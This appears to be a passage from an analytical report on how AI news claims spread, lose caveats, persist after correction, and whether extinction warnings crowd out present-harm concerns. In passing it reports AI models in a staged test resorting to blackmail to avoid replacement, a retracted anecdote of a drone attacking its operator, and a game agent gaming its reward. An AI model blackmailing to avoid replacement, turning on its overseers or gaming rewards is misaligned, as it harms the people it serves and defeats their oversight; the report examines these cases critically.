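One argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on security tests, and that no disaster had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI traced the similar results to comparisons with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger version. Some tests were also so easy for both models that they couldn't show a gap.

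The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the program and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview beat earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already scanned it. Less thoroughly checked software might have far more flaws left to find.

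In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox summarises the dismissive position as the view that small, open models can do similar things "with the right setup". Without those last four words, a claim about what experts can achieve with effort becomes a claim that Mythos is nothing special.

The BBC reasonably asked whether Anthropic was acting responsibly or making a "carefully calibrated publicity move". People who say "It's only a marketing stunt" answer that question without evidence. A company can want publicity and still be describing a real ability, and the AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell the model, also measured an improvement.

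"Just autocomplete" is also partly true, because a language model does write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The phrase leaves out what those predictions can produce, which for Mythos Preview included working exploits for real flaws.

Reassurance can spread faster than warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes a game in which a disaster might or might not strike, and players could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the warnings were true. In a later experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that. These findings don't contradict the triclosan result, because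 the players were sending simple signals, not retelling stories. They do suggest that people may underrate a danger they haven't yet experienced.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made one of the popular explainers about Mythos. When critics called it too alarmist, he said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether they were right. Few people on either side put a number on their doubt. By late June the argument had begun to move on, and Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that Western intelligence agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such cyber capabilities away from attackers.

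### Conditions, probabilities and sources

Retelling removes three things that readers need to judge a finding: the conditions under which it holds, how likely or certain it is, and its source. The blackmail headline lost all three. The GPT-5.5 comparison lost a condition, which version of Mythos Preview the testers had used.

People who post about a finding can make a condition harder to drop by putting it inside the claim, as in "in a staged test, models resorted to blackmail". Removing it then requires rewriting the sentence, which some people will do. A condition in a second sentence or a later reply is easier to leave out. If each retelling kept a caveat 46% of the time, the rate at which news stories repeated caveats about causes, about 10% of versions would still have it after three retellings (0.46³).

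Probabilities are harder to report because often nobody has measured them. An author can copy Epoch AI's "3 to 13 months" and write "sometimes" where Anthropic did, but nobody knows how often models will blackmail people in real companies, and an honest author would say so. Blaine and Boyer's experiment suggested that even a stated probability may not slow the spread of an alarming claim.

An author can always name a source, and a name in the text is more likely to survive than a link, which is lost in a screenshot. Whether later retellings keep the source depends on other people. Jagiello and Hills' result suggests that readers who go back to the source will get more of the facts right, even if they stay just as worried.

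A post about the blackmail test could read: "In a staged test by Anthropic, AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they had no other way to avoid replacement." At 21 words, it is short enough for any platform, and a plain repost would keep the full wording.

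## Why some AI stories last

A story can reach millions of people in a day and be forgotten within a week, while one that never reaches a large audience can still come up in talks, comment sections and arguments years later. Coxon's thread got nearly half of its first five days' views overnight, but that speed is weak evidence of whether people will still repeat it in 2028. The best recent data on the difference between spreading fast and lasting come from TikTok videos about food.

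### Food scares on TikTok

Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, searched TikTok for alarming phrases such as "toxic food" and "never eat this" and for neutral ones such as "meal prep ideas". Their final dataset had 97,234 videos uploaded between December 2018 and February 2026.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash model labelled each video using a list of ten signs of alarmism, including words like "poison", claims that a food is banned in other countries, and footage of products being thrown away. A video counted as a fear video if it had at least two signs, or one sign and an alarming overall tone. Calmly presented recalls and allergy alerts did not count, so the label covers videos that create *unnecessary* fear, which is close to what this report calls sensational.

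Two people also labelled 986 of the videos by hand. They agreed on 90.5% of them, but most videos are obviously harmless, which makes agreement easier. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini identified nearly all the videos that both people called fearful, but about a third of the videos it labelled fearful did not count as fearful in the final human judgement. These mistakes put ordinary videos in the fear group, which should make the differences look smaller than they are. Every difference grew when the researchers kept only Gemini's most confident labels.

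| Typical (median) video | Fear | Other | Ratio | Ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 | 0.38 | not estimated |
| Share rate | 0.142% | 0.061% | 2.3 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Discussion half-life | 1.82 days | 1.03 days | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Fear videos got 62% fewer views than other videos, but viewers were about twice as likely to share them. Multiplying the medians gives about 1.5 shares for a typical fear video and 1.7 for a typical video of another kind, so fear videos were shared nearly as often despite their much smaller audience.

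The controls account for a video's views, length, upload year and type of search term, but not its creator's follower count, which the researchers did not collect. Small accounts could explain some of the gap in views. The groups also overlap a lot. If you picked one fear video and one other video at random, the fear video's discussion would have the longer half-life only about 57% of the time.

The toughest check was limited to creators who had posted both kinds of video. Their fear videos still got 22% more shares per view, but the half-life was only 7% longer, which could easily be chance. This comparison is too small to refute the main result, but discussions may last longer because of who makes these videos rather than the fear in them.

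Comments under fear videos were more argumentative than frightened. Anger and disgust were much more common there than elsewhere, while fear was only slightly more common (4.6% of comments against 3.4%). In a sample of 3,000 replies, 13.9% of those under fear videos corrected a health claim, compared with 4.4% elsewhere, and 9.1% escalated the alarm, compared with 1.0%. Both kinds of reply therefore keep a thread active.

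Shin and Chaudhary can't tell whether viewers kept coming back to argue or TikTok kept showing the videos to new people. In one video, seen 693,000 times, a clinician tells parents to stop letting their children eat Takis, a brand of corn snack. Half of the video's comments came more than 234 days after it was posted, which is hard to explain by returning viewers alone.

One condition for the food result to carry over to AI is that people would need a reason to care about the claim after it leaves the news. Everyone eats every day, and someone who uses a chatbot every day has a similar reason to care about how much water it uses, but few people have a daily reason to think about one researcher's resignation. On Bluesky, the number of posts about DeepSeek fell quickly once its new model was no longer news.

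The study compares food scares with ordinary food videos, mostly recipes and nutrition advice, so it can't show whether a sensational warning outlasts a careful one. A similar study of AI stories would also need to collect both kinds of warning, along with the dates of their comments.

### How attention fades and returns

Most topics fade quickly, and they have been fading faster. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter, hour by hour, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics rose and fell more steeply, though their peaks were no higher. They found the same trend in film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments, but hardly any in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic.

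Their model treats topics like species competing for food, with attention as the food. In simplified form, the growth rate of a topic is

growth = *r* × (1 − boredom − competition)

Here *r* is how readily people copy each other's posts. Boredom depends on how much has appeared about the same topic, with older posts counting less and less as people forget them. Competition depends on how much people are posting about everything else.

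Suppose a story about a rogue AI has been shared so widely that boredom is 0.8, while competition is 0.3. The bracket is then −0.1, and the story shrinks. Some months later, boredom has halved to 0.4 and competition is unchanged, so the bracket is +0.3 and the story could grow again. But growth is also proportional to the number of existing posts, so a topic almost nobody is posting about needs a push from outside before it can take off.

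Stories rarely fade completely. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) examined how a million users of a website attended to thousands of stories, and found that the stories' novelty faded more slowly than it would have if it had dropped by a constant percentage each hour. As a result, some people still remember a story when something draws attention to it again.

A new incident can revive an AI story, as when a real drone strike reminds people of an invented one. Anniversaries can do the same, since journalists look back at ChatGPT every November. A quotable source helps too, because "an Air Force colonel said" or "MIT found" lets people repeat a claim without defending it. News outlets can also revive a claim by using it as background in a story about something else. No study in this field has measured how much each of these contributes.

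### Repetition and belief

People who half remember a claim are more inclined to believe it when they see it again. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, then later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. The old ones get higher ratings, probably because familiar sentences are easier to take in.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones, where 50% would mean no effect. For news headlines the effect was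 0.17 standard deviations, or about 57%. Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts.

Paraphrasing a claim seemed to increase belief in it as much as repeating it exactly, so a claim can benefit from being retold even if the wording changes. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, though the second encounter added the most.

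The effect almost disappeared (0.10) when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. Telling people that a particular statement was false could reverse the effect, but simple "false" labels did little in the few studies that tested them. General warnings that some of the material might be untrue made no detectable difference.

### What a correction leaves behind

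Correcting a false claim usually reduces its effect on people's thinking but doesn't remove it completely. The effect that remains is called the claim's *continued influence*. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a small remaining effect of r = −0.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation. But corrections worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction arrived late, and popular AI claims often meet all three conditions.

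Laboratory studies may also overstate how well corrections work. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found that corrections of false claims invented for an experiment had an effect of r = 0.48, compared with r = 0.14 for corrections of false claims already in circulation.

A 2023 review by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín became known for finding that debunking scientific misinformation doesn't work on average. Its main estimate, 0.19 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable from zero, came from pooling how much corrections helped with how much of the false belief remained. Critics objected to the pooling and said 18 of 52 papers they checked had cited the review as evidence that corrections fail. In a 2025 reply, Chan and Albarracín counted only six and repeated the figure for corrections alone, which was 0.39. As people passed the finding on, they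 left out that it combined two measures.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, goes further and distrusts all such averages because they mix good studies with bad ones. He calls an average of this kind "evidence that there are numbers". His warning is fair for every figure here, including the 0.37 for repetition, because the underlying results vary widely. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes only that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and that it works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

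Frightening claims may have more influence after correction than hopeful ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes an experiment in which corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative falsehoods equally, but the negative ones had a larger effect to begin with, so some of their influence remained. If the same holds for claims about AI, a retracted story about a disaster will have more lasting influence than a retracted story about a cure.

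### How late Community Notes arrive

On X, the correction most readers see is a Community Note, which appears under a post only after users who usually disagree have rated it helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a post typically reaches 80% of its audience in about 15 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes eventually rated helpful appear before a post has had half its views.

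Users often write a note quickly but take much longer to agree on it. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts on which users had asked Grok to check a claim. The first note was written a median of half an hour after the first such request, while the first visible note took 7.3 hours. Of the 4,565 posts with a written note, only 968 got a visible one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never collected enough ratings for a verdict.

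The shortage of raters is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in, though notes on science posts were less likely to disappear.

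Fact-checking replies appear on misleading X posts before Community Notes do (*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, 2025), but readers have to open the thread to see the replies.

Shin and Chaudhary think notes might work better against scares that build slowly than against viral ones. Their data support this. A typical fear video had received only a quarter of its comments after about 14 hours, so a note that took 15 hours would still arrive before most of the discussion. But views may come earlier than comments, and a note corrects only one of the thousands of posts that repeat a lasting claim. *Community Notes Across Platforms* found claims that had received notes on X circulating on Bluesky both before and after the note appeared.

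### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. As PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* retells his account, a drone in a simulated test had to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the goal, so when the operator said no, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

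None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society added to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied ever running such a simulation. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* pointed out that the story's only source had now retracted it.

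The person who claimed that a US Air Force AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation corrected the claim within days, and major fact-checkers repeated the correction. Yet on 4 June Axbom (2023) was already seeing people cite the story in articles and talks, and complained that it was "just too good". The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* added the correction as an update beneath that headline. *US Air Force AI drone ‘killed operator, attacked comms towers’ in simulation* (2023), from the Greek news site Protothema, was still online in December 2025, and its opening sentence still described the drone deciding to kill its operator.

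Real events have since given people reasons to bring it up again. *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (OECD, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Air Force had an AI-enabled drone fire a missile in a test over California, with a human making the firing decision. The same month, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators found no link to a human operator in the wreckage. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a campaigner's newsletter citing the *New York Times*, reports that the drone's onboard AI had picked out propane tanks it was trained to recognise, but missed them and hit a wall near people who were sheltering.

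That drone did what its makers built it to do, but did it badly. This is a different danger from the one in Hamilton's story, in which a drone turns on the people giving it orders. The test Hamilton described in 2023 probably never took place. His scenario is a plausible illustration of a real problem, but it is not evidence of how often that problem occurs.

### A bottle of water for every prompt

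The claim about AI's water use started with careful research. In 2023, researchers led by Shaolei Ren at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used a half-litre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on where and when it ran. Data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply them also use water. In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, published a much higher figure of 519 millilitres for one 100-word email written by GPT-4. Most people now repeat the higher figure, often as "every prompt uses a bottle of water".

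Nobody retracted the earlier figure, but in 2025 companies published their own figures for water use. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave an average of about 0.32 millilitres per query, and Google gave 0.26 for a typical text prompt to its Gemini app.

| Estimate | Water per answer | Answers per half-litre bottle |
|---|---|---|
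| Ren's team, GPT-3 | 10–50 ml | 10–50 |
| *Washington Post*, GPT-4 email | 519 ml | 1 |
| Mistral | 45 ml | 11 |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.32 ml | about 1,560 |
| Google, Gemini app | 0.26 ml | about 1,900 |

Google's figure counts only the water used for cooling at its data centres. Ren criticised it for leaving out the water used by power stations, but that omission explains little of the gap. The *Post* assumed that one email took 140 watt-hours of electricity, while Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt. The *Post*'s figures imply 3.7 millilitres of water per watt-hour, including the water used by power stations. At that rate, a typical Google prompt would use about 0.9 millilitres, and one bottle would cover more than 500 prompts.

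The best estimate for a short text prompt is therefore about a millilitre of water, though broader accounting and other systems can give much larger numbers, as Mistral's figure shows. An AI agent that works for hours on one instruction will use far more, and a per-prompt average is no use for estimating how much. A new data centre can also strain a dry town's water supply however little each prompt uses. The local disputes over this are real, and they keep reviving the per-prompt figure even though it has little to do with them.

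### "95% of company AI projects fail"

In July 2025, MIT's NANDA project published a report on how businesses were using generative AI. It drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects, and concluded that 95% of organisations were getting zero return. In August, *Fortune* reported that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week, and commentators linked the fall to the 95% figure, which brought it a second round of coverage.

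The 5% that succeeded were a share of all the companies studied, including those that had never tried anything. 60% of companies had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked benefit. The success rate among companies that ran a pilot was therefore 25%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a success rate of 80% among those that ran a pilot.

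Failure also meant only that nobody had noticed a marked, lasting gain in productivity or profit. A pilot that saved each employee ten minutes a day could count as a failure. Later in 2025, about three quarters of executives surveyed by the Wharton business school reported a positive return, while in a McKinsey survey only 39% reported any effect on their company's overall profits. Executives have reasons to be optimistic about projects they approved, so these surveys aren't conclusive either. No trustworthy failure rate exists, and any figure from 2025 describes much weaker models than companies use now. The fairest short version of the MIT result is that three quarters of pilots of specialised tools had not yet shown a marked, lasting gain by mid-2025.

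### A true story that lasted

In December 2016, OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei described an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the AI learned to maximise points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored about 20% more than human players.

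The boat story illustrates the same problem as the drone story, but nobody is killed in it. In both, designers reward a system for something close to what they want, and the system pursues the reward at the expense of the goal. The boat's behavior really happened and was recorded on video, and the example has lasted for ten years. DeepMind researchers used it in 2020 to explain this problem, and it remains a standard illustration in talks and courses on AI safety.

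Accuracy doesn't seem to have determined which of these stories lasted. The boat story did, as did a retracted anecdote, an estimate hundreds of times too high for a typical prompt, and a percentage with the wrong denominator. Each pairs an impressive name with an image or number that fits in one sentence. This is consistent with the finding that repetition increases belief in true and false statements about equally.

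Whether a story was true did matter when somebody checked it. A speaker who uses the boat story can answer a sceptic by playing the video, while one who uses the drone story has to withdraw it and may lose the audience's trust in the argument it was meant to support. The boat story has lasted mostly among people who work on AI, who do check, and the drone story spread further among people who had no reason to check.

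Four stories are too few to show how much accuracy helps a story last, especially since all four were chosen because they lasted. Accurate claims might last more often than false ones, but a list of only the stories that lasted would not reveal it. To find out, researchers would need to collect several hundred AI claims in the week each first appeared, check them against their sources, and count how many people were still repeating each one a year later.

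## Whether alarming warnings crowd out accurate safety concerns

People have limited attention, so a frightening story that spreads widely might push out less dramatic problems. In September and October 2026, when talk of human extinction filled the news after Jacob Coxon's resignation, several journalists and academics argued that warnings about a future catastrophe were drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Some thought the warnings also helped companies sell AI.

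### The distraction argument

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She didn't claim to know whether the executives believed their own warnings, because her argument doesn't depend on it.

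In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Ball (2026) blamed years of deference. He argued that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best, so they rarely ask what a claim like Coxon's is based on, which lets the industry choose what the debate is about. Ball doesn't want to argue about the probability of extinction, since that would mean accepting the industry's framing.

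Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that doom stories help companies overstate what their software can do, make it easier to pass laws that protect those companies, and let news outlets collect clicks without challenging anyone powerful. He thought the press was neglecting pollution, harm to workers and artists, and the collapse of American regulators. But Bode attacked a stronger claim than the one that made Coxon famous. He wrote that Coxon's main concern was software that had already become sentient, whereas Coxon's most quoted lines were about what the companies were racing to build.

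The argument that alarming warnings crowd out other concerns goes back to at least 2023. That year, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Nation complained that such warnings were drowning out stories about present harms, and an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A Noema essay expressed concern that regulators, the public and researchers would neglect surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

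People who call extinction warnings a distraction have already decided that extinction is not an accurate safety concern. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, sums up a standard principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible will see any attention to it as wasted, while someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that it is above 10% within a decade will think it the most important AI story. Much of the disagreement over whether these warnings are a distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is.

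Critics also can't assume that warnings about present harms are accurate. For example, the claim that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water overstates the water used by a typical short prompt by a factor of hundreds.

### Does doom sell AI?

Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the marketing argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and says a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful because both want to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations.

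Some of Serazio's own evidence conflicts with the claim that predictions of doom sell AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies advertising to customers promise help with a book club or a small business, not catastrophe. Investors may respond differently from customers, but Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. In 2024, a year after doom had supposedly begun to sell AI, Musk was the only head of a Big Tech firm who said outright that AI threatened human existence.

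*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the distraction argument requires showing that extinction talk caused the hype and investment, and that these then drew effort away from present harms. It questions the first claim because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. It also notes that OpenAI's restrictive agreements seem to cover discussion of every kind of harm, which would be odd if the company wanted extinction talk to hide other harms. The paper accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

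Many people who give warnings also seem to mean them. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon denied that his thread was a marketing stunt and said executives express more fear in private than to the press. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon. Christiano was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. Their apparent sincerity is a good answer to the charge of cynicism but not to Lennard's objection, since a sincere warning can draw attention away from other things as easily as a cynical one.

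### A smaller share of a larger total

Alarming warnings could crowd out accurate safety concerns in people's minds, in the news or in law, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. In each case, a falling share is easy to mistake for a falling amount. For example, accurate stories could become a smaller share of a news site's AI coverage even if the site published as many of them as before.

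| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 | 90 |
| Immediate harms | 60 | 75 |
| Other AI stories | 32 | 35 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** |
| Immediate harms as a share | 60% | 37.5% |

The share of stories about immediate harms fell by more than a third, but the number the site published rose by 25%. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that stories about extinction had displaced those about deepfakes and job losses.

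The rising count doesn't disprove crowding out either. If the site would have published 90 stories about immediate harms in October without the extinction debate, the debate displaced 15 of them. A researcher has to estimate how many the site would have published otherwise, perhaps from the earlier trend or from similar sites that ignored the debate.

Some channels have a fixed capacity, such as a radio bulletin with ten items or the feed of a user who looks at 100 posts a day. Even there, stories about extinction don't have to displace other AI stories. If the user's feed goes from five AI posts a day to twelve and still includes three about immediate harms, the extra seven have replaced posts about other subjects, such as football or the weather.

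### One worry does not seem to replace another

Hoes and Gilardi did the main experiment on whether alarming warnings crowd out other concerns in people's minds, testing what they call the distraction hypothesis. They ran it three times in 2024, with different participants each time: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

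The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but they mostly didn't.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
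|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted for the many tests the researchers ran, and by convention a value under 0.05 counts as a detectable effect. Only one of the seven changes is a fall. It narrowly misses that threshold, and the larger June study found no sign of it. By a rough estimate, the June results are precise enough to make a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely for either likelihood or impact.

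The experiment has clear limits, though. People saw five headlines once and answered questions straight away, while someone on X may see extinction posts every day for a month. The control group saw no headlines, so the experiment tests whether reading about extinction reduces other worries, but not the effect of extinction posts replacing posts about deepfakes. Over several weeks, users whose feeds changed in that way might worry less about deepfakes because they had stopped hearing about them.

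Some summaries of the result, including the paper's own title, are also stronger than its text. The text reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, while the title says that extinction narratives "do not distract". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which fits the data better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, leaving open what happens to news coverage, funding and regulation.

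### What polls found before and after the thread

The events of September 2026 were a much bigger exposure than five headlines, and polls give some idea of what followed.

In a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The survey ran from 24 to 28 September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in May. The polls used different wording and answer options, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. Even so, there is no sign that Coxon's thread made many more Americans want AI to slow down, perhaps because most of them already did.

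Fear of extinction from AI may have risen. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. By mid-September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a higher figure, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) had attributed a similar finding to a Politico poll. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. But people can be "concerned" about something they think unlikely, so the rise from 53% to 73% is partly due to the different question.

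Two 2026 polls suggest that fear of extinction has not displaced worry about jobs. In March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In September, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) still found concern about jobs, and most people wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

| Subject | Before 8 September 2026 | After |
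|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center), 71% (YouGov) | 64% (Labow) |
| Extinction | 53% think it likely (SmarterArticles) | 63% fear it (Common Dreams), 73% are concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Jobs | 7 in 10 expect fewer (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About 8 in 10 want the government to make protecting workers a priority (Ortutay and Sanders) |

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, that about eight in ten adults also wanted the government to keep AI under human control. They interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose biggest worry, more than two weeks after the thread, was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

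These questions are poorly suited to detecting whether one concern displaces another, because respondents can call everything very important. A ranking can show displacement where there is none, because if extinction moves up the list, something else has to move down, even if people worry about it as much as before. None of these polls asked the same people for the same ratings every month, which would avoid both problems. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac's School of Computing and Engineering, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

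### News, searches and funding

In Google searches from January 2022 onwards, interest in "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright was higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before them, while interest in autonomous weapons fell.

In a simple statistical model of those searches, one standard deviation more interest in extinction was associated with 0.3 standard deviations less interest in copyright, but 0.3 more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model showed no clear effect for most subjects. It assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

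Critics of the extinction narrative benefited from the debate. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers faster around the time the debate took off. Critics also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five. This raised the foundation's annual support for the group from about $114,000 to $443,000. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so the 2023 grant is better evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a gradual decline.

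Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, examined search data up to late August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, despite the 2023 statement and a string of international summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news stories linked chatbots to suicides. By March 2026, Media Tech Democracy had published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). For most of the period before Coxon's thread, extinction therefore drew too little attention to crowd out much else, which is consistent with its 8% share of views of videos critical of AI.

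Nobody appears to have published a count of AI news by topic before and after the thread, so the evidence on the 2026 news agenda is anecdotal. Data centres were still prominent in major midterm races in early October, Ortutay and Sanders report. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published on 24 September, used the talk of catastrophe to introduce the damage its writer saw in fields such as war and health care. Articles like this one could mean that extinction stories draw coverage to other AI harms, or that writers on those harms now have to open with extinction to get published.

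Researchers could test whether alarming warnings crowd out accurate safety concerns by sorting articles from August and November 2026 into the harm categories that Allaham and colleagues used for earlier news, then counting both the articles and their shares. September alone would be a poor comparison because one resignation dominated that month's coverage.

### Laws on deepfakes, children and jobs

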